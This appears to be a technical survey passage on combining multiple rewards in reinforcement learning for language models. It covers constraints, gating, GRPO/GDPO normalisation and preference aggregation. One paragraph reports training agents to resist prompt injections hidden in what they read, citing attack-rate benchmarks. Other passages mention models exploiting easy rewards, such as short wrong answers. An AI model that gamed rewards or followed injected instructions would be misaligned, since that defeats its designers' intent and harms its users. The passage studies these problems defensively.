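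Suppose training finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round and uses a step size of 0.1. When the policy is A, source 2 is 0.5 below its level and the multiplier rises by 0.05. When the policy is C, source 2 is 0.3 above its level and the multiplier falls by 0.03. The multiplier stays near 0.25 only if there are five rounds of C for every three of A. Averaged over rounds, the policy gives C 62.5% of the time, but the final policy either always gives A or always gives C.

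Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In single runs, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Curves averaged over several runs looked stable, which may be why people overlook the problem.

One could keep every policy from training and draw one at random for use. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the constraint only on average over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly. They instead add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Each multiplier then has a unique best policy, which changes smoothly with the multiplier. In the three-response problem, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 and a multiplier of about 0.28 give the right mixture.

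Lu and colleagues tested this on a problem with two actions. The first action earns 1 unit of the first reward and none of the second, and the second action does the reverse. The second reward must average at least 0.7, so the optimal policy chooses the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. A standard method was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds, while their method, which also shrinks the multiplier slightly at each step, converged. They prove that the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε is of order 1/ε^3.5, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates.

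Another remedy is an "optimistic" update, which replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If a constraint's shortfall has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, the multiplier moves as if the shortfall were already 0.1, so it slows before it overshoots. Li and colleagues compared this with standard updates on almost the same two-action problem, with a KL penalty toward a reference policy. The optimistic updates converged, but the standard ones still oscillated, even though the penalty makes the best policy unique for each multiplier.

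### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constraints into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, in which zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labels are essential because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so a limit on them would otherwise be meaningless.

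Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they considered this too hard to guarantee and limited the average cost instead. Under an average limit, a very safe response can offset a harmful one. In the three-response problem, requiring at least 0.5 for source 2 on every response would force the policy to always give C, and it would score 0.8 on source 1 instead of 0.875. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods have tightened the average constraint. HC-RLHF requires safety with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

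Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating (a score fitted to wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The multiplier does not account for all of this improvement, because the researchers also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

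A more direct test compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. In theory, because the training includes a KL penalty, some fixed weight has the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. The multiplier therefore probably helps by finding a good weight during training, rather than by reaching policies that no fixed weight could.

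Li and colleagues repeated the training in 2026 with the same starting model and the released reward and cost models. They chose large step sizes to make standard updates unstable. Standard training ended with degraded safety, while the optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better on reward and safety. The scores came from the models used in training, so this is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence that people would prefer the answers. The experiment applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and kept a standard policy update. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that correcting only one side is not enough for some problems.

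### Lexicographic ordering

With a multiplier, a gain in one reward can still offset a loss in another at some rate. A lexicographic ordering prevents this. It ranks policies by the most important reward and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a gain on a lower-priority objective as "not exchangeable" for a loss on a higher-priority one.

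Exact ties are rare, so the lower-priority rewards seldom matter. If source 2 comes first and c = 0.8, the agent chooses B and source 1 gets nothing, although choosing C would reduce source 2's return by only 0.2. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method, credited to Gábor and colleagues, that eases this problem with thresholds. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the best return available for objective i after taking action a in state s. The method replaces it with min(bᵢ, Qᵢ(s,a)), so that all values above the threshold bᵢ tie. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the highest capped value for the first objective, then chooses among them by the second, and so on.

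With a threshold of 0.5 for source 2, B and C now tie, so the method picks C for its higher reward from source 1. It picks only single actions, so it misses the mixture worth 0.875. The loss is larger with c = 0.4, because only B reaches the threshold and its reward from source 1 is 0. The CMDP's solution in that case is a coin flip between A and B, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 from each source.

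In longer problems, the cap is a non-linear function of the return, which breaks the Bellman recursion, as under ESR. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees and report that agents trained with them sometimes fail to reach the goal.

The reward is also easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas, using five primary and four secondary yes-or-no checks. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of checks it passes. This rule is meant to keep secondary checks from diluting the signal. But an idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones earns 7, while one that passes all nine earns 5, which reverses the intended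 priority.

### Gated rewards

A gate applies a priority to each response separately. An easy reward r_k counts only when a harder reward r_l reaches a threshold t:

r_k counts in full if r_l ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. They also trained with their own variant, GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately before adding them.

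Keeping a response short is much easier than getting it right, and with equal weights a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. Liu and colleagues first tried lowering the weight on length. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of responses to AIME contest problems that ran over the limit, which shifted by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25.

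They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, so a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. Each table cell shows accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4 / 85.6% | 50.2 / 2.1% | 53.3 / 29.2% | 53.1 / 0.2% | 57.7 / 12.3% |
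| AMC | 82.9 / 57.2% | 83.8 / 0.6% | 82.9 / 8.6% | 84.0 / 0.3% | 85.9 / 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 58.2 / 60.6% | 60.2 / 1.1% | 59.1 / 10.3% | 59.7 / 0.4% | 60.8 / 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.6 / 26.0% | 94.1 / 0.5% | 93.2 / 2.7% | 93.9 / 0.1% | 93.9 / 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8 / 41.8% | 53.2 / 0.2% | 53.2 / 2.5% | 53.8 / 0.1% | 53.4 / 1.0% |

The gate made responses longer in every case. With GDPO, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on AIME and by less on AMC and Olympiad. With GRPO, it rose only on AIME and fell on three of the other four benchmarks. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the over-length rate, as expected, but only once the gate was in place.

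*H²R* (2026) provides similar evidence from a mathematics model rewarded for good intermediate steps. Accuracy was 45.65% when those rewards required a correct final answer, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. These figures match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so if the test was that small, the differences could be chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, recommends gating over retuning weights when a model exploits an easy reward. It warns that the model learns nothing if the gate almost never opens, and suggests starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or using easier problems early on.

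Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that training with a stricter gate made a driving model worse. The reward was a score that drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules. On real scenes, the model's overall score fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612. Treating three of the rules as constraints, with multipliers inside GRPO, raised it to 0.774. The result may differ from Liu and colleagues' because their gate removes only the length reward. A wrong answer still loses the correctness reward, so the model can learn from it, but the driving score is zero whether the car breaks one rule or several.

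Girgis and colleagues also used constraints for school mathematics problems, minimising length while requiring correct and well-formed answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gave correct answers 88.7% of the time, using an average of 257 tokens. GDPO reached 76.8% with 127 tokens, and an older constrained method, which trains an extra network to predict returns, reached 89.1% with 328 tokens.

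### When nobody knows the achievable level

All these methods except the strict ordering need a threshold, and the designer often doesn't know which levels are achievable or how much they would reduce the other rewards. With c = 0.8, raising the level for source 2 from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the reward from source 1 by only 0.075, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces it by another 0.4. If the level is set to 1.1, which is impossible to reach, the multiplier rises without limit. Once it passes 4, the best policy is "always B", which earns nothing from source 1 and still violates the constraint. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, make a related criticism of lexicographic methods, many of which need prior knowledge to tune their thresholds.

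Constraint levels are easier to choose when they are stated in units that people understand. Girgis and colleagues set them as rates, such as no at-fault collision in 99% of scenes. Stating a level this way doesn't make it achievable, however. On the real test scenes, which were harder than usual, their model avoided at-fault collisions 95.7% of the time and stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time.

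Training can also determine the level. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) optimises the most important reward first, then improves the second while keeping the first within a small tolerance of the value it has reached. The tolerance ensures that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, and it shrinks as training continues. This works well if the designer wants as much of the first reward as possible, but not if a lower level is enough, as in the example where source 2 requires only 0.5 but could reach 1.

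*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes training one policy that takes the threshold as an input, so that a designer can see the trade-offs before choosing a threshold. It is difficult to keep this policy safe at thresholds not used in training. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) starts with loose limits, because strict ones can prevent the agent from finding high-reward behaviour, but someone still has to choose the final limit. Other methods need no reward levels because they limit how far each objective may move the policy, measured by KL divergence.

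## Reward scale and normalisation in language-model training

Weights, multipliers and gates change the reward before training uses it. Most reinforcement learning for language models then rescales it by comparing each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. This normalisation keeps the updates at a steady size, but with several rewards it also changes how much each one affects training.

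### How GRPO computes advantages

GRPO, which several of the experiments above used, works in four steps:

1. The current policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt, often 4 to 16.
2. Each reward function scores every response, and the weighted scores of response j add up to a total Rⱼ.
3. The advantage of response j is Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's totals) / (standard deviation of the group's totals).
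4. Every token of the response receives this advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update.

GRPO uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. This is simpler and takes less computation than older methods, which train a second network to predict the return and use that prediction as the baseline. To get each response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean from the response's total reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. If all four totals are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

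Because of the division, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as 10, leaves the advantages unchanged. But the division does not put the separate rewards on a common scale. In tool calling, a common task, the model has to write correct calls to outside software. The usual correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1, so the total mostly reflects correctness.

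### Different rewards with the same advantage

Liu and colleagues found a further problem with GRPO, which can compute the same advantages from different reward totals. This can happen with just two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (with divisor G − 1) is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. The table compares GRPO with two alternatives: leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and normalising each reward separately before adding.

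| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without division | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±1 | ±1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |

Liu and colleagues argue that, compared with a response that earns neither reward, a response that earns both should produce a stronger signal than one that earns only one. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves a general version of the problem. When the rewards are added before the advantage is computed, the advantage depends only on the total, so responses with the same total always get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ.

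It is less clear whether this second kind of collapse is a fault. If the weights express what the designer wants, two responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. Normalising each reward separately doesn't always distinguish such responses either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0. Liu and colleagues write that separate normalisation would not, but with equal weights it does, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel.

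### GDPO

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, published their alternative in January 2026 as Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It replaces GRPO's advantage with the following calculation:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group's mean from every score and divide by the group's standard deviation σₖ. This gives Aₖ,ⱼ for response j.
2. Add the results with the designer's weights: Sⱼ = w₁A₁,ⱼ + … + w_K A_K,ⱼ.
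3. Subtract the mean of S over the whole batch of prompts and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The batch step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards, and without it some training runs failed to converge. It divides every response's S by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of the responses.

Within one group, GDPO still ranks responses by a weighted sum of the original rewards. The effective weight on reward k is wₖ/σₖ, which varies from prompt to prompt, so one point of a reward counts for more when the responses hardly differ on it.

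For the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
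| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation solved the two-response example as well as GDPO, but the trained model never produced the right format. This is probably because format affects the reward by only 1 point, while correctness can affect it by up to 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives all prompts equal influence, including those where responses differ only in format. Without the division, those prompts contribute little.

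Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps in the mathematics experiment with correctness and length rewards. With the 1.5B model, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks and broke the length limit less often. The largest difference in accuracy was on AIME, where the model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. GRPO's correctness reward also began to fall after about 400 steps. With Qwen3-4B, GDPO did better on AIME and Olympiad, tied on MATH, and did slightly worse on AMC and Minerva. The length limit reduced this model's AIME accuracy under both methods, from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO.

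For the coding experiments, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, but GDPO's rate of over-length responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

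Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, proposed the same separate normalisation without the batch step. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way to identify aircraft, flowers and cars, its accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than with GRPO.

Four other groups have run both GRPO and GDPO while testing their own methods: Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (*Make Sparse Rewards Count*, 2026); He, Bi and colleagues (*SAW*, 2026); Hu, Jing and colleagues (*CorrGRPO*, 2026); and Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026). The table gives average accuracy. The benchmarks differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

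| Experiment | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5B | 48.46% | 50.37% |
| | 3B | 52.57% | 53.66% |
| He and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| | 3B | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | 1.5B | 45.52% | 44.12% |
| | 4B | 62.14% | 60.82% |
| | 7B | 58.26% | 57.45% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% |
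| Hu and colleagues, coding | 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| | 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| | 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| | 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% |

GDPO's gains in accuracy are therefore less reliable than the original paper suggests. It did better on format and length in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, where it raised correct formatting from 81.01% to 97.11% for the 1.5B tool-calling model and produced fewer over-length answers for all three mathematics models. Their mathematics figures come from step 50, a tenth of the training Liu and colleagues used, so GDPO may have needed more training to recover accuracy.

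*What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts with GDPO-style training, none of which beat a baseline that gated the other rewards on correctness. The paper's diagnosis is that the plain version failed because normalising each of its five rewards diluted the correctness signal. Another attempt ran out of memory, so normalisation does not explain every failure.

### Easy rewards and near-constant rewards

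Normalisation partly explains why lowering the weight on length had so little effect with GRPO in the mathematics experiment. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong, so that only length differs. Halving the weight on length then halves both the differences between total rewards and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by, so short answers get the same advantage as before. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same effect in language-model agents that received a small extra reward at each step. When that reward caused most of the variation within a group, its coefficient cancelled out, and the paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction.

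GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they don't cancel in this way. But moderately reducing the weights had little effect there too, probably because rescaling doesn't make the harder reward easier to earn.

Putting rewards on an equal scale can also be harmful in itself. In the example below, based on one by He and colleagues, all four responses score close to the maximum on reward 1, and the small differences between them are noise. On reward 2, only the first response has made progress. The standard deviations use divisor G.

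| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.73 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.47 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.95 |

Reward 1 has a standard deviation of 0.035 and reward 2 has one of 0.35, so GDPO weights a point of reward 1 about ten times as heavily as a point of reward 2. Response 2 ranks first because of a 0.05 fluctuation. GRPO handles this case correctly, but it has the same weakness when the useful reward is still small. In another example from He et al., the noise and the real signal are both about 0.03, so they cancel and the response that made progress gets an advantage of 0.

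*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, for a given noise level and number of responses, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate on a prompt is at least proportional to 1 divided by the variance of the reward. If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.01, this lower bound rises 25-fold.

### Rewards that saturate at different times

A reward saturates when nearly all responses score close to its maximum. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward began to climb only after that. Under GDPO with equal weights, a saturated reward still has the same nominal share of the advantage as a reward the model is just starting to learn.

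Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), the method that He and colleagues propose, sets the weights from the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

CVₖ = σₖ / μₖ, ωₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + … + CV_K).

SAW computes both statistics over the whole batch. It multiplies the raw rewards by ωₖ when used with GRPO, and the normalised rewards by K·ωₖ when used with GDPO. If the four responses in the table were the whole batch, reward 1 would have a CV of 0.04 and reward 2 a CV of 1.73. Adding SAW to GDPO would then give response 1 an advantage of 1.73 and response 2 an advantage of −0.56, which would restore the right order.

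SAW raised tool-calling accuracy in all four comparisons, though by at most about 1 point. With the 3B model, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 35.58% to 36.62%, just above GRPO's 36.27%. On a summarisation task scored out of 20, it raised GRPO's score from 18.20 to 18.80 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. It added less than 3% to training time, whereas an alternative that compares the gradients of the different rewards added 159% to 189%.

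One weakness of the CV is that it depends on where zero is. A reward with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 has a CV of 1. Adding 3 to every score cuts the CV to 0.14 without changing how responses compare with each other. He and colleagues shift rewards with negative values by their known minimum. Reward models fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so He and colleagues suggest shifting their scores by the lowest score in the batch, but they did not test this. They also tested only two rewards at a time.

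Wang and colleagues measure saturation directly, as the share of the reward's range that the batch has already reached. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies the normalised rewards by

wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ, where sₖ = (mean − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The exponent γ sets how strongly saturation counts, and γ = 0 gives ordinary GDPO. Wang and colleagues also derive the value of γ at which a response's advantage changes sign. In the table, where reward 1 is 95% saturated and reward 2 is 20%, response 2's advantage becomes negative once γ exceeds about 0.32.

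The largest comparison trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to give correct and short answers, with several runs for each method. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 33.2% with GRPO, 42.6% with GDPO, 47.4% with SAW and 49.9% with SA-MRPO. Results varied by about 2 points between runs, so SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is modest. SA-MRPO's answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. Before training, the model's accuracy was 47.8% and its answers averaged 2,212 tokens. In single runs with Qwen2.5 models, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length limit more often in 10.

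SA-MRPO assumes that a reward far below its maximum can still improve. If a reward's best achievable average is 0.4 out of 1, its multiplier never falls below 0.6 when γ = 1. The method also does nothing to prevent a decline in a reward that the model has already learned.

### Rewards that rarely differ within a group

Normalising each group equally does not give rewards equal influence over a batch, because a reward contributes nothing when all the responses to a prompt get the same score. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, the chance that a group contains both scores is

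1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance that a group of four responses contains both successes and failures is 87.5% at a success rate of 50%, but only 7.8% at a success rate of 2%. With 16 responses, the chance at 2% rises to 27.6%.

Zheng and colleagues measure a reward's influence by the sum of its squared advantages. Under GDPO, every group in which the reward varies contributes G − 1, so reward k's total is proportional to πₖ, the share of groups in which it varies. Their method, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA), evens out the totals by multiplying reward k by √(π_max/πₖ), up to a cap, where π_max is the largest share for any reward.

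DARA sped up learning but had a smaller effect on final accuracy. With DARA, the 1.5B tool-calling model took 14 or 15 steps to reach an average format reward of 0.8, compared with 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. The 7B mathematics model took 50 or 56 steps, depending on the version of DARA, to keep 99% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 142 with GDPO. At step 50, a version that amplifies only positive advantages had an accuracy of 58.31%, compared with 57.45% for GDPO. The version that amplifies both positive and negative advantages had fewer over-length answers but an accuracy of only 55.96%.

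DARA treats a nearly saturated reward in the opposite way to SAW and SA-MRPO. The table shows the multiplier each method would give to three 0-or-1 rewards, relative to the reward with a 50% success rate, for groups of four and γ = 1.

| Success rate | DARA | SAW | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 | 7.0 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 98% | 3.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

All three methods give more weight to a reward that the model rarely earns, but they differ on a reward it earns 98% of the time. DARA gives that reward more weight because the few remaining failures are scarce information, while SAW and SA-MRPO give it less because little is left to gain. The better choice depends partly on whether the remaining differences reflect real failures. A response that exceeds a word limit has failed, but a difference of 0.05 in a judge's score may be noise. The choice also depends on how much the last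 2% matters. Preventing badly formatted calls may justify losing some accuracy if they crash the software, but preventing slightly long answers probably doesn't. SMOPD avoids setting these weights in a single run by training a specialist on each reward and then merging the specialists.

### Correlated rewards

Rewards often measure overlapping things. Hu and colleagues train coding models with seven rewards, four of which are for valid syntax, compiling, running without errors and passing every test. Each of these four requires the ones before it, so a program that passes every test earns all four.

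They point out that GRPO already adjusts for such overlap. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so GRPO's denominator is larger when rewards rise and fall together. But rewards with a large range dominate that sum. In their example with three rewards, the one with the largest range accounts for 91% of it. CorrGRPO therefore replaces each covariance with the correlation ρ, which has no units:

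Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of the group's totals) / √(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ).

The sum runs over all pairs of rewards, including each reward with itself, and leaves out any reward that is constant in the group.

This formula reintroduces the collapse that GDPO removes. With two responses and totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, the denominator is 1, and the advantages are ±0.5. With totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary and are perfectly correlated. The four correlations sum to 4, so the denominator is 2 and the advantages are again ±0.5. Liu and colleagues would count this as lost information, but if the two rewards measure the same success, counting it once is reasonable.

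Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes. CorrGRPO gave the highest average pass rate at every size, 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points above GRPO. The 7B model solved 24.12% of the LeetCode test problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.79% with GRPO and 16.23% with GDPO, but fewer of its programs ran without errors than with either of the other methods.

They also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, the attack success rate for the 7B model fell from 13.53% with GRPO to 6.17% with CorrGRPO. On Agent Security Bench, another such benchmark, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.38% to 47.88%.

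CorrGRPO leaves the numerator unchanged, and Hu and colleagues prove that its update for any one prompt has the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. Its gains must therefore come from changing how much influence each prompt has or the overall size of the updates. A reward with a large range can still determine which response to a prompt ranks highest.

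## Aggregating the preferences of different people

Normalisation gives every reward a similar spread, but a similar spread does not show that two people care equally about an outcome. A designer who trains one policy for several people needs a rule for trading one person's return against another's. Such a rule is called a welfare function. Three are common:

- **Utilitarian welfare** is the sum of everyone's returns.
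- **Max-min welfare**, also called egalitarian welfare, is the return of the worst-off person.
- **Nash welfare** is the product of the returns, or its n-th root for n people.

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the power mean. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, write it as (α₁J₁^p + … + αₙJₙ^p)^(1/p), where the returns Jᵢ must not be negative and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. With equal weights, p = 1 ranks policies by the sum of the returns, p close to 0 ranks them by the product, and a very negative p ranks them by the minimum.

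Let the two sources in the three-response problem be two people. With c = 0.8, "always C" maximizes all three functions. With c = 0.4, all mixtures of A and B tie for the highest utilitarian welfare, while the coin flip maximizes both max-min and Nash welfare.

In the earlier example, doubling person 1's rewards changed which option had the highest sum of rewards, although neither person's preferences had changed. The table extends that example to all three welfare functions, with c = 0.4.

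| Person 1's rewards | Utilitarian | Max-min | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Any mixture of A and B | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| Doubled | Always A | A 1/3, B 2/3 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| Increased by 1 | Any mixture of A and B | Always B | Always B |

Doubling person 1's rewards helps them under the sum but hurts them under max-min, because they now look better off. The sum requires a common unit for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Max-min requires comparable levels, and Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each person. Choices alone provide none of these, and Alamdari and colleagues note that economists and philosophers have long been sceptical of comparing utilities between people.

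One approach is to rescale each person's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. The result no longer depends on arbitrary units, but the rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so someone who finds a decision mildly annoying counts as much as someone whose job depends on it.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Standard language-model training fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, without explicitly choosing a welfare function. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting model averages the choice probabilities of different groups of annotators, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. If 80% of annotators choose A over B nine times in ten, and the other 20% do so one time in ten, the pooled probability of choosing A is 74%. The fitted model then scores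 A 1.05 higher than B, although the majority's own scores favor A by 2.2 and the minority's favor B by 2.2.

Averaging people's choice probabilities can rank responses differently from averaging their rewards. Suppose A is worth 2 more than B to 60% of people and 4 less to the rest. B is better on average by 0.4, but the pooled model predicts that 53.6% of choices will favour A, so it scores A higher. This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out, so a very strong preference affects the pooled probability little more than a fairly strong one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooled choice rates cannot reliably identify the response with the highest total reward unless the curve is a straight line.

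When there are more than two responses and each can have any score, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by Borda score, which is an old voting rule. A response's Borda score is its win rate, meaning the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The ranking matches because the fit makes every response's predicted win rate equal its actual one, and a higher fitted score means a higher predicted win rate. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, but its Borda score is 60% and Y's is 70%, so the reward model scores Y highest. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs alternative training losses whose best fits follow other voting rules.

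Real reward models must also generalise from features of the text, and this can produce worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a fitted model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates such a case with groups of 60% and 40%. A voting-based method that enforces unanimous preferences never violated them, but with enough data its top choice was exactly as bad for the worst-off group as the pooled model's.

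### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues go further and state what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. It has five premises:

- **Groups:** the population consists of groups, and group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons.
- **Rewards:** each group chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. No response's feature vector is longer than D.
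- **Data:** there are unlimited comparisons, and the pooled model reproduces the average choice probabilities exactly.
- **A distinct group:** the diversity between two groups is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference in how often they choose the first one. Group u is further from some group j than any other group is, by a margin ε > 0.
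- **Training:** the policy maximises reward minus β times the KL penalty, and no response's probability falls below a fixed minimum.

The alignment gap for group u is the value of u's best policy minus the value of the policy trained on the pooled reward. Both values use u's own reward and include the KL penalty.

The proof has three steps. Group u contributes only a share η(u) to the average, so the pooled probabilities differ from its own by at least ε(1 − η(u)). A small change in a reward model's parameters can only change its probabilities slightly, so the pooled parameters must differ from u's by at least ε(1 − η(u))/(4D). Different rewards then lead to different policies, and any departure from u's best policy lowers the value for u. The published bound is

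gap ≥ λ/(64β²L) · ε(1 − η(u))/D²,

where λ measures how well the features distinguish responses and L is larger when the minimum probability is smaller. The bound rises as a group becomes smaller or more unusual.

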